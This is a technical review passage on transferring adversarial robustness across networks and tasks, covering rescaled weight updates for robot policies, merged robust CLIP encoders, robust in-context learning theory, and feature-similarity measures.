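A single update from another suite raised success on Goal from 22.2% to 87.2%. However, averaging two useful updates did worse than using the better one alone. The group's main technical contribution is an explanation of this problem and a remedy for it.

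### Why averaging weakens the update

Averaging shortens updates that point in different directions. The midpoint between a place ten metres east of a starting point and one ten metres north of it is only about seven metres from the start. For two updates of equal length r whose cosine is c, the average has length

$$\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert_2=r\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

The Spatial and Object updates had a mean length of 10.600 and a cosine of 0.0942, so they were almost at right angles. The formula gives 7.840, and Zhang and colleagues measured 7.841, which means that the two updates must have been almost equally long. Their remedy, SN-TRV, keeps the direction of the average but restores its length to the mean length of the sources. It therefore multiplies the average by

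$$\lambda=\frac{10.600}{7.841}=1.352$$

This calculation uses nothing from the target. To check the choice, the group also tried four other multipliers on the target policies:

| Multiplier | Length of update | Goal, fixed patches | Long, fixed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.84 | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| 1.25 | 9.80 | 91.8% | 74.6% |
| 1.352 | 10.60 | 95.4% | 79.4% |
| 1.414 | 11.09 | 93.6% | 76.2% |
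| 2 | 15.68 | 74.2% | 54.4% |

The calculated multiplier did best on both suites, although its lead over 1.414 is small enough to be chance. Doubling the average is the same as adding both updates in full, and it did worse than adding the Spatial update alone, so the gains from two robustness updates don't simply add up. Doubling also cut clean success on Long from 93.2% to 76.8%.

### Adaptive attacks and physical trials

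Fixed patches make any defence that changes the encoder look stronger than it is, because the attacker made them for a different network. The adaptive results are therefore more informative. When patches were remade for each policy, SN-TRV's success fell from 95.4% to 81.2% on Goal and from 79.4% to 46.6% on Long. That still closes 93% of the gap to the target's own adversarial training on Goal and slightly more than all of it on Long, where that training gave 43.8%. With 500 attempts each, the 2.8-point difference on Long could easily be chance.

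The group also tested another policy, π0, on a real tabletop arm with printed patches. For each of four tasks, they took updates from two other tasks and ran 100 trials. The patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and SN-TRV raised it to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from adversarial training on the target task. Single updates helped much less than in simulation, averaging 27.5%. The published results do not include patches remade for the defended physical policies, or those policies' success without a patch, so their robustness and the defense's effect on normal performance are less certain than in simulation.

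### The update inherits the source defence's weaknesses

Xu and colleagues' defence has a more serious weakness, which its updates pass on to other networks. Earlier in 2026, *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group as the November study, introduced a stronger patch attack called AGSD. When a policy chooses a movement, it gives more weight to some parts of the picture than to others, which is called attention. AGSD makes the policy attend to the patch instead of the object or the arm, and also disturbs the encoder's features. The same paper proposes a defence, SARF, which trains the encoder so that the policy attends to the same places whether or not a patch is present.

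The November study compared updates from both defences on OpenVLA, an older single-camera policy. Each cell shows success on Goal, then on Long.

| Policy | Clean | EDPA patch | AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79.2% / 53.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Xu and colleagues' defence, trained on the target | 77.2% / 51.0% | 60.4% / 27.6% | 2.8% / 1.0% |
| Xu and colleagues' defence, transferred | 74.4% / 52.2% | 59.2% / 27.4% | 2.0% / 0.8% |
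| SARF, trained on the target | 79.0% / 53.4% | 74.6% / 46.0% | 73.0% / 43.2% |
| SARF, transferred | 76.2% / 52.0% | 72.4% / 44.0% | 71.8% / 43.2% |

Each transferred update scored within about two points of the same defence trained directly on the target network, even where that defence was nearly useless.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a limit on which attacks the update covers, but it is also a problem for their main results. AGSD uses patches of the same size as EDPA, so it is a stronger attack within essentially the same threat model. OpenVLA's robust accuracy with the transferred version of Xu and colleagues' defence is therefore only 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long. The 95.4% and 79.4% on OpenVLA-OFT come from the same kind of update, and the study does not report how those policies perform against AGSD. Without a defence, OpenVLA-OFT failed every Goal and Long task under AGSD.

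The SARF updates are therefore the best evidence that robustness was transferred, with success rates of 71.8% and 43.2% against the stronger attack. However, the November study remade patches only for updates from Xu and colleagues' defence, not for the SARF updates. When the SARF paper remade AGSD patches for a SARF-trained policy, success stayed at 73.5% on Goal and 43.2% on Long, which is encouraging but doesn't test the transferred version.

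The papers' reference figures also differ without explanation. Xu and colleagues reported that OpenVLA with their defence succeeded on 26.1% of Goal tasks and 8.8% of Long tasks under EDPA, less than half the rates the November study found for the same defence. This difference might be explained if Xu and colleagues made their patches for the defended policy.

### Is there a single robustness direction?

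Updates from different suites both protected the same targets, but the cosine between them is 0.0942, which is too low for adversarial training to have made the same change twice. This seems to rule out a "more robust" direction in weight space that is roughly the same for every task. The cosine is still far above chance. Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001, and these encoders have many more weights than that, so their chance value would be even lower.

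Two updates of equal length always have some direction in common, however, namely that of their average. If d is half the difference between them, then

$$\Delta_{\text{Spatial}}=\bar\Delta+d,\qquad \Delta_{\text{Object}}=\bar\Delta-d$$

and d is at right angles to the average. Each update therefore moves the encoder 7.84 units along the average direction and about 7.1 units sideways, in opposite senses. If only the common movement mattered, the Spatial update, the Object update and their plain average would all work equally well. On Long, they gave 68.6%, 60.6% and 62.0% success against fixed patches, and on Goal 87.2%, 80.0% and 76.6%. The undefended policies managed 10.0% and 22.2%, so the common movement could explain most of the benefit, with a smaller contribution from the sideways part.

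That does not prove that a common direction exists beyond these two suites. The plain average also contains half of the Spatial update and half of the Object update, and each half might protect the policy in its own way. Updates from more suites would help test whether there is a common direction. If each update had a length of 10.6 and every pair had a cosine of 0.0942, the average of a very large number of updates would have a length of about 3.3. That average would be the part common to all tasks, and researchers could rescale it and test it on its own.

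An experiment by Zhang and colleagues counts against the idea that robustness lies mainly where the two sources agree. They divided the encoder into groups of layers and weights, kept the average update only in the half of the groups where the sources agreed most, and rescaled the result to the usual length of 10.6. Success was six points lower on Goal and nearly nine points lower on Long than with the full average update, though the idea predicts it should have been at least as high. The study lacks a control that uses a random update of the same length, which would show how much of the gain against fixed patches comes merely from changing the encoder that the attacker had studied.

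The most likely explanation is that all four suites have the same weakness, which can be repaired in many ways. Xu and colleagues noticed that the patches their attack produced looked like robot arms. They suggest that the encoders had overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training picture. All the LIBERO suites show the same kind of arm in simulated scenes, so an encoder that learns on one suite not to react to a false arm should resist the same attack on the others. This supports the weak claim. A test of the strong claim would need targets with different robots, cameras and surroundings.

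### The need for shared starting weights

The source and target models were as similar as the domains. Within each type of policy, their encoders had the same architecture and initial weights, and Zhang and colleagues never moved an update between types. For π0 in simulation, the source and target may have been the same network before the defence. Both source updates started from the same clean checkpoint, and Xu and colleagues describe the public π0 model as a single network fine-tuned on all four suites. If so, the rise in success from 32.8% to 71.4% on Long shows that adversarial training on some tasks protects the same network on others, but not that an update works on a second network.

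Shared starting weights matter because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the positions of their weights but not the network's outputs. If two networks were trained from different starting weights, the same position may hold part of an edge detector in one and part of a colour detector in the other. An update made for the first would then change the wrong weights in the second.

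Several groups have tried to translate updates between such networks. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders one network's units to match the other's before moving the update. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) rotates the update into the target's coordinates, which preserves its length. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) aligns the coordinate systems on both sides of each weight matrix. These methods are designed for updates that teach a network an ordinary task. Applying one to a robustness update would be a much harder test of portability than any experiment in which the networks share a starting point.

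Two robust networks can be hard to merge even when they start from the same weights. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) wanted to combine the strengths of TeCoA and FARE, the two ways of making CLIP's image encoder robust. TeCoA does better on the ImageNet classes it was trained on, and FARE usually does better on unfamiliar datasets. Both start from the same CLIP weights, but their training goals are so different that the encoders diverge, and the group reports that merging them afterwards is unstable.

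Their method, CARE, therefore merges the encoders while they are still learning. One encoder trains with TeCoA's loss and the other with FARE's, each on its own adversarial examples. An extra term in each loss rewards agreement with the other encoder on clean images, which keeps the two sets of weights close together. After every step, the weights of a third encoder move a thousandth of the way towards the average of those two sets. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for the larger of two CLIP models. The "partners" are the first two encoders at the end of CARE's training.

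| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained alone | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained alone | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| CARE's TeCoA partner | 49.4% | 28.4% |
| CARE's FARE partner | 37.6% | 33.3% |
| CARE, merged | 47.1% | 34.5% |

The merged encoder did better on the unfamiliar datasets than either of the encoders it was made from, so averaging weights can produce something better than a compromise between two kinds of robustness. On a smaller CLIP model, though, the merged encoder scored 25.4% on ImageNet, below the 28.6% of TeCoA alone. CARE also took 83 hours to train, compared with about 50 for either method alone. Nguyen and colleagues then put the larger encoder into LLaVA without changing anything else. At 4/255, accuracy on VQAv2 was 34.8%, three to four points higher than with TeCoA's or FARE's encoder, while the COCO captioning score was about the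 same as FARE's.

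## Learning a robust procedure that adapts to unseen tasks

Distillation, weight updates and merging all change the network we want to make robust. An alternative is to train a single network once to learn new tasks robustly from examples. Its weights then stay fixed, and robustness transfers through the procedure it has learned for turning examples into a classifier. A fixed feature, such as x₁ in the two-coordinate example, helps only if the labels depend on it, but a procedure can use the labelled examples to select the right coordinate for each task.

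### In-context learning

In-context learning is a transformer's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model can label a film review as positive or negative when its input also includes ten labelled reviews. The labelled examples are called demonstrations, and the unlabelled input is called the query.

To make this robust, a developer trains the transformer on many tasks and lets an attacker alter each query. The demonstrations stay clean. With T training tasks, demonstrations D_t, a query x_t with label y_t, and an attacker who can move the query by a distance of up to ρ, training looks for weights Θ that solve

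$$\min_\Theta\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho} L\big(y_t\,f(x_t+\delta;\Theta,D_t)\big)$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with tasks in place of pictures. A user with a new task then needs clean examples of it, but no adversarial examples or further training.

Kumano (2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that, for one family of tasks, an adversarially trained transformer's error under attack on unseen tasks approaches the lowest possible error as the numbers of training tasks and demonstrations grow.

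### A family of rotated tasks

Every task in the family has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. To produce an input, draw a vector a from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, rotate it by a matrix U, and multiply by the label:

$$x = y\,U a$$

The two classes therefore form two clouds of points with the same shape, centred at Uμ and −Uμ on opposite sides of the origin. Each task has its own U, chosen uniformly at random from all rotations and reflections, but all tasks share μ and Σ. In two dimensions, a new task is the same pair of clouds rotated or reflected.

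The attacker's reach ρ must be shorter than μ. Otherwise the attacker could move the centres of both clouds to the origin and make the clouds indistinguishable.

### The robust Bayes classifier

The robust Bayes classifier for a task is the rule with the lowest possible error under attack, even among rules designed with full knowledge of the distribution. For these tasks it is linear: it multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and returns the sign. Before rotation, and with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the coordinates, the best weights without an attacker are μᵢ/λᵢ, so a coordinate counts for more if it is strong or has little noise. With an attacker, the best weights are

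$$h_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},\qquad\text{where } \tau\ \text{solves}\quad \tau\,\lVert(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\rVert_2=\rho$$

The left side of the equation for τ rises steadily from zero towards the length of μ, so the equation has exactly one solution. Kumano credits this characterisation to earlier work and uses it as a step in the proof.

Suppose that the mean is (2, 0.5), the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the attacker can move an input by a distance of 1. The error of any linear rule with weights w is

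$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu^{T}w-\rho\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. Setting ρ to zero gives the clean error.

| Rule | Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 2 and 50 | 0.000004% | 99.995% |
| Robust Bayes classifier (τ = 0.77) | 1.13 and 0.64 | 1.1% | 12.9% |
| Weights proportional to the mean | 2 and 0.5 | 1.7% | 13.7% |
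| First coordinate only | 1 and 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The ordinary rule relies on the second coordinate because it has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and almost always has the right sign. But its mean is just 0.5, and an attacker can shift it by 1, twice that mean. The ordinary rule's average score for the correct class is 29, and the attack lowers it by 50. The robust rule adds 0.77 to both variances. This barely changes how it treats the noisy first coordinate, but it makes the rule treat the second as if its variance were about 78 times its true value.

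No rule can do better than 12.9% error, because an attacker can force that much by shifting every input of class y by the same amount, −yτh. In this example, the shift is 0.87 in the first coordinate and 0.49 in the second, for a total length of 1. It moves the centre of the positive class from (2, 0.5) to (1.13, 0.006), so the second coordinate becomes almost useless for classification. The best classifier for the shifted clouds errs 12.9% of the time. The robust rule has the same error against the strongest attacker, so neither the classifier nor the attacker can improve.

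### How the transformer computes the rule

Kumano's proof concerns linear transformers, which leave out the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to weight their inputs. The input is a matrix Z with one column per demonstration, containing x with its label y underneath, and a last column containing the query with a zero underneath. Each layer computes

$$Z\leftarrow Z+\frac1N\,P\,Z M Z^{T} Q\,Z$$

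where N is the number of demonstrations, P and Q are trained matrices, and M hides the query column so that it cannot affect how the network reads the demonstrations. After the last layer, the number under the query is the prediction.

The product ZMZᵀ/N contains two averages over the demonstrations. The average of yx approaches the rotated mean Uμ, and the average of xxᵀ approaches U(Σ + μμᵀ)Uᵀ, which describes the rotated spread of the data. The network combines these averages into a weight for each coordinate of the query, so it doesn't have to compute U separately. The prediction is linear in the query.

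Depth determines which combinations the network can produce. In the proof's construction, one layer gives a multiple of the mean μ, and each further layer multiplies by the covariance Σ once more, so L layers give linear combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. The robust rule divides by λᵢ + τ. A polynomial in Σ can reproduce this division if it equals 1/(λ + τ) at the variances that occur. If the mean has components in directions with r different variances, a polynomial of degree r − 1 is enough, so r layers are enough. This is the theorem's depth condition, L ≥ r.

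In the example r is 2, so the polynomial is a straight line and the robust rule is

$$h = 1.29\,\mu - 0.73\,\Sigma\mu$$

A one-layer network of this kind would use weights proportional to the mean and get 13.7% of attacked inputs wrong. The second layer reduces this to 12.9%.

Kumano then shows that one set of weights produces exactly this mixture for every rotation, building the weights layer by layer. Each layer corrects the network's response for one of the r values in the data's spread, in a way that prevents later layers from changing that response, and the final layer handles the last value. With N demonstrations instead of infinitely many, the averages are slightly wrong, and the error under attack exceeds the best possible by an amount of order 1/N.

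### Adversarial and ordinary training

Good weights could exist without training ever finding them. Kumano therefore proved a second result about the weights that minimise the adversarial training loss, within a bound on their size. On every task in the family, their excess error under attack is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

with high probability. Both terms have to shrink. A million training tasks do not make up for a handful of demonstrations, because the demonstrations are the only source of information about the new task's rotation.

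The argument has three steps. First, with unlimited data, the adversarial loss has a unique minimiser, which points in the direction of h. Second, with T tasks, the measured loss differs from its true average by about 1/√T. Third, a network with a low average loss cannot fail badly on just a few rotations, because its weights for the query are a polynomial of limited degree in U, and such a polynomial can't be large at one rotation and negligible everywhere else.

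Ordinary training instead leads to the weights μᵢ/λᵢ, however many tasks and demonstrations the network sees, so its excess error stays at a fixed positive value (87 percentage points in the worked example). But if r is 1, for instance because all the variances are equal, the ordinary and robust weights point in the same direction and ordinary training is just as robust.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best weights, which gradient descent may not do. For two-layer networks with r at most 2, Kumano proved that an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent finds them, but only when it trains a single matrix and stays within a bounded region.

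### Lower clean accuracy and more demonstrations

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy here too. In the example, the clean error rises from almost zero to 1.1%. Kumano proved that when r is at least 2, the adversarially trained transformer stays worse on clean inputs by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many tasks and demonstrations.

A robust learner also needs more demonstrations. Kumano studied tasks with d coordinates in which the mean has length about √d and the attacker can cancel all but a constant part of it. When d is large, one demonstration is enough to come within a fixed distance of the best clean error, but the number needed to come equally close to the best error under attack grows in proportion to √d.

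A single demonstration gives a very rough estimate of the mean's direction, because the noise is about as long as the mean itself. Without an attacker this hardly matters, since the two clouds are so far apart that even a badly tilted boundary separates them. An attacker removes nearly all of that distance, and the loss from the tilt is then larger than the distance that remains. Averaging N demonstrations reduces this loss to about √d/N, so N has to be of order √d before the remaining distance exceeds it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, although the theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies it.

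### What carries over to a new task

The transformer infers each task's rotation from the demonstrations, but its training doesn't require it to infer τ, the constant that sets its level of caution. This constant depends on the mean, the variances and how far the attacker can perturb an input. These are the same in every training task, so the network can store τ in its weights.

The unseen tasks are also less varied than they sound, because each is the same geometric problem in a new orientation. Rotation preserves distances and leaves the attacker's ℓ2 ball unchanged, so the best error under attack is the same for every task. This would not hold for an ℓ∞ attacker, because rotation changes the cube of allowed perturbations. The damage to a linear score would then depend on the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1, that sum is 1 if all the weight lies on one coordinate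 and √d if it is spread evenly over d coordinates, so rotating a task could make it much harder.

The worked example shows what can go wrong when a new task has a different mean. Suppose the training tasks have mean (2, 1.5), with the same variances and attacker as before. The attacker can no longer push the second coordinate from its average past zero. The right constant is then only 0.02, and the error under attack is close to zero. Now suppose the learner gets a task with mean (2, 0.5). Even if it estimates the new mean and variances perfectly from the demonstrations and carries over only its old constant, its weights are 1.96 and 16.7, and it errs on 96% of attacked inputs, although an error of 12.9% is possible.

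The opposite mistake does much less harm. A learner that applies the constant 0.77 to tasks with the mean (2, 1.5) errs on about half a percent of attacked inputs. Training on tasks where robustness is harder to achieve may therefore be safer, at least in this example.

These figures describe a hypothetical learner. The theorem does not determine what Kumano's transformer would do outside its training family, because the transformer's polynomial only has to be correct at the variances used in training. In principle, a network could learn to adjust the constant, since the demonstrations contain the mean and variances it depends on. Kumano lists tasks with different means or covariances as future work. The theorem shows that a method for locating robust directions can be portable while the amount of caution still depends on the training family. This is a precise version of the weak claim, in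 which two domains are similar if they are identical up to a rotation.

### The earlier theorem

The earlier paper *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) allowed more variety in one respect. It studied a single-layer linear transformer under an ℓ∞ attack. In each training task, one strong coordinate equals the label exactly and all the others are weakly correlated with it, and the strong coordinate differs from task to task. Unlike the training tasks, the test tasks may have several strong coordinates, different feature sizes and any number of irrelevant coordinates.

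The best weights have an exact solution. After ordinary training, the transformer adds up all the coordinates with equal weight. After adversarial training, it weights each one roughly by how strongly it follows the label in the demonstrations, so a strong feature of size α contributes in proportion to α² and a weak one of size β in proportion to β². With α = 160/255, β = 8/255 and an attack about as large as β, the ordinary transformer becomes vulnerable when weak features outnumber strong ones by about 20 to 1, and the adversarially trained one when they do so by about 400 to 1, ignoring constant factors.

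The guarantee is much weaker than the later one. It bounds the average margin (the score for the correct label after the attack), and a positive average doesn't imply high accuracy. For example, a classifier with a margin of 10 on a fifth of the inputs and −1 on the rest has an average margin of 1.2 but is wrong 80% of the time.

If the attack is strong enough, the one-layer transformer fails completely, and the best it can do is set all its weights to zero. With weak features of size up to 0.1, this happens at an attack budget of about 0.94 for 20 coordinates, but at 0.13 for 3,072. Yet returning the sign of the coordinate with the largest absolute value solves these training tasks at any budget below 0.5. The one-layer transformer cannot express this robustness, so the limit comes from the network rather than the data distribution. Kumano later used several layers to address a related limitation,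 though for a different family of tasks.

Kumano and colleagues also examined fine-tuning their robust transformer on clean data. Updating only the matrix P preserves its robustness, while updating only Q turns it back into the vulnerable version. As with the fine-tuning of robust features, whether robustness survives depends on which weights are updated. In-context learning avoids this problem because it doesn't update any weights.

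### Experiments on synthetic tasks

Kumano tested the later theorem on tasks with 100 coordinates. Ten of them carried information, each with a different variance, so r was 10. The attacker's reach was 0.8. The network's prediction is linear in the query, so Kumano could calculate the worst attack exactly, which rules out gradient masking. With 40,000 training tasks and 100,000 demonstrations, a ten-layer network essentially reached the robust Bayes error. A two-layer network came close, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary.

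A smaller run with 1,000 training tasks shows the effect of the number of demonstrations. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% / 52.8% | 92.4% / 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 500 | 98.7% / 39.6% | 94.1% / 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

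The formulas for the robust Bayes classifier give 94.3% clean and 77.8% robust accuracy for these tasks, so the adversarially trained network had almost no room to improve. The ordinary network generally became less robust as demonstrations made it more accurate, though its robust accuracy varied a lot between runs. The theory predicts this decline, because the rule that the ordinary network is approaching has 99.3% clean accuracy and only about 5% robust accuracy.

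Kumano restricted each layer of the network to four trainable numbers, in a form that treats all rotations alike. The experiment therefore confirms that training finds the right rule within that form, but it doesn't show that an unrestricted transformer would learn the symmetry.

### Experiments on images

The earlier group tested their one-layer transformer on pairs of classes from standard image datasets, such as the digits 3 and 8. They set the weights to the values the theory predicts instead of training a network for each dataset.

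| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary weights, clean / robust | Adversarial weights, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |

A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% robust accuracy on two equally common classes. The MNIST result is well above 50%, but the CIFAR-10 result is below it. The low CIFAR-10 result is less surprising because the perturbation budget was about three times the usual 8/255, but it is not evidence of useful robustness on photographs.

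Kumano's later experiments were closer to practice, using six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention. The models were trained on pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. Each test task used classes absent from training and included 50 clean demonstrations per class. Kumano compressed every picture to 256 or 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training pictures vary most. The attacker altered those numbers.

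| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 25 and 39 points, against attacks that included two from AutoAttack. But most of the gain only brought the network up to the 50% it would score by always giving the same answer. It finished less than three points above that level on Tiny ImageNet and 12 points above it on Caltech-256. The attack was strong, equivalent to changing every colour value in the picture by about five steps out of 255, or roughly twice as much per value as the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10. Kumano did not adversarially train a network on the test classes themselves, so we can't calculate how much of the gap to such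 a network was closed.

Still, this experiment goes beyond the theorem, because some robustness carried over to new classes even though pairs of photographed classes do not share a mean and covariance up to rotation. The Caltech-256 result is the better evidence of this transfer.

### Robust few-shot learning

Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) had tried the same training scheme on few-shot image networks years before, in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, and called it adversarial querying. In each training round, they sampled a small task, adapted the network to a few clean examples of it, attacked the query images, and then updated the starting network so that the adapted one would do better under attack. The main difference from in-context learning is that adapting to a task changes some weights, usually only those of the last layer.

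The tests used Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, with five clean examples of each class. None of the classes had appeared in training. The attack was 20-step PGD on the pixels, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. All but one of these results are for R2-D2, an adaptation method that fits a new linear layer to frozen features.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot training | 73.0% | 0.0% |
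| Adversarial training on all classes at once, then a new last layer | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| ADML, an earlier robust few-shot method | 47.8% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |

The second and last rows compare the reuse of robust features with training for robust adaptation. Both networks had the same architecture and adapted to clean examples by updating only the last layer. Adversarial querying was more accurate with and without an attack, and its robust accuracy was five to six percentage points higher for each of the four adaptation methods that Goldblum and colleagues tried. So a network can learn something useful about adapting robustly that ordinary adversarial training does not teach it. The size of the gain under AutoAttack is unknown, and a robust accuracy of 31.5% is low in absolute terms.

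The network also had to learn robust adaptation during its original training. When Goldblum and colleagues trained a few-shot network normally and used adversarial examples only while adapting it to the new task, its robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet rose from 0.03% to just 1.55%. During the original training, attacking both the queries and the examples used for adaptation was no better than attacking the queries alone.

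### In-context learners already in use

The most widely used in-context classifiers outside language are models for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL. Their developers train them on many artificial tables, and a user then supplies labelled rows from a real one. This training includes no attacker, so Kumano's results suggest the models are vulnerable. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on a credit-scoring dataset in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They measured robust accuracy only on rows from the class that the attacker wants to disguise. Under an attack that kept the altered rows realistic, it was 8.5% for the second version of TabPFN and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model.

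Djilani and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and gradually replaced the demonstrations with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. On the credit data, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% and worked better than adversarial fine-tuning of the weights. A specialised model with its own adversarial training reached 81.5%. By contrast, Kumano and colleagues calculated that a fixed set of attacked demonstrations did not help an ordinarily trained one-layer transformer. Larger transformers may make better use of such examples, and Djilani and colleagues also renewed the attack as the demonstrations changed.

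A learner that takes its rule from demonstrations also needs those demonstrations to be genuine. Both of Kumano's theorems assume that the attacker cannot alter them. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) examines attackers who alter demonstrations to control the answer to a clean query. Adversarial training also helped against these attacks. Longer contexts helped when the number of corrupted demonstrations stayed fixed, but not when the attacker corrupted a fixed proportion of them. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests similar attacks on table models, including flipped labels and hidden triggers planted in the labelled rows. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* studies a transformer that learns from rewards instead of labels, and trains it against a population of attackers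 who falsify the rewards. A company that licensed a robust in-context learner would avoid the cost of adversarial training, but would still have to protect the examples it supplies.

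## Whether robust networks grow alike and share weaknesses

The strong claim is that robustness transfers equally well however much the source and target networks differ. Testing this requires a measure of that difference, but the available measures give conflicting results. Adversarial training may also make networks similar even if they started out very different.

### Comparing the features of two networks

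Researchers usually run the same pictures through both networks and record the features from the second-to-last layer. This gives each network a table with one row per picture and one column per unit. Nobody can compare the tables entry by entry, because the order of the units is arbitrary and the networks may have different numbers of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced what is now the most common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). If R and R′ are the two tables, with every column shifted to an average of zero, then

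$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^{T}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{T}R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^{T}R'\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The numerator grows with the covariances between the units of one network and those of the other, and the denominator scales the score to run from 0 to 1. Rotating or rescaling a network's features does not change the score.

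Because CKA depends on correlations, it can give a high score to networks that rely on different features. Haydn Jones gives an example in a 2022 blog post, *a better index of similarity*. One network has a single unit that responds to cats' ears, and another has a single unit that responds to cats' tails. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two units. If half the pictures show a cat, and ears are visible in all of those pictures and tails in 90% of them, CKA is 0.82.

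Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, compared networks using image inversion, the technique that Ilyas and colleagues used to rewrite training pictures. Suppose one network detects cats by their tails and another by their ears. If a picture of a toucan is rewritten so that the first network's features match those of a cat picture, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and the second network's ear unit does not respond to it. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average similarity between networks, measured by CKA, was 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much lower on inverted ones.

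*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) proposed much the same test at the same time and called it STIR. For each picture, they search for a counterpart that has almost identical features in a reference network. They then run the pictures and their counterparts through a second network and calculate the CKA between the two sets of features. A high score means the second network also treats each picture and its counterpart as the same. The table shows their results for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how often the two networks gave the counterparts the same label.

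| Reference network | Second network | CKA on ordinary pictures | STIR | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Conventional | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
| Robust | Conventional | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Conventional | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

CKA on ordinary pictures gives the two conventional networks a slightly higher similarity score than the two robust ones, but STIR gives the robust pair a much higher score. The conventional networks had learned features that are correlated in CIFAR-10 but stop being correlated when someone changes the pictures, as an attacker does. STIR is therefore more relevant to robustness research.

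Even the robust pair was similar only on typical counterparts. When Nanda and colleagues searched for counterparts that made the second network respond as differently as possible, STIR fell to 0.10 or less for every pair.

### The modified universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that all networks trained for a task learn much the same features. Jones and colleagues found little support for it among conventional networks, but they found that networks with different architectures were more similar when they were more robust. They therefore proposed a modified version, in which such networks learn similar features if their training constrains them enough, as adversarial training does.

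The two-coordinate example shows why robust networks could grow alike. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, and that this sign is the label. A conventional network can use either coordinate or a mixture of both, so two networks may have little in common. If an attacker can flip the sign of x₂ but not of x₁, every robust network must rely on x₁. Adversarial training leaves fewer usable features, so networks can differ less in which ones they use.

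But some of the increase may come from the method. Inverting a conventional network usually changes the starting picture so little that a person can hardly see the difference. The result is much like an adversarial example for that one network, so there is little reason to expect other networks to respond to it. Inverting a robust network takes visible changes, which any good classifier might detect. The table above gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A conventional network gave the same label to 56% of the counterparts made for a robust network, and a second robust network did so for about 90%. Visibility alone would not explain the gap between those figures.

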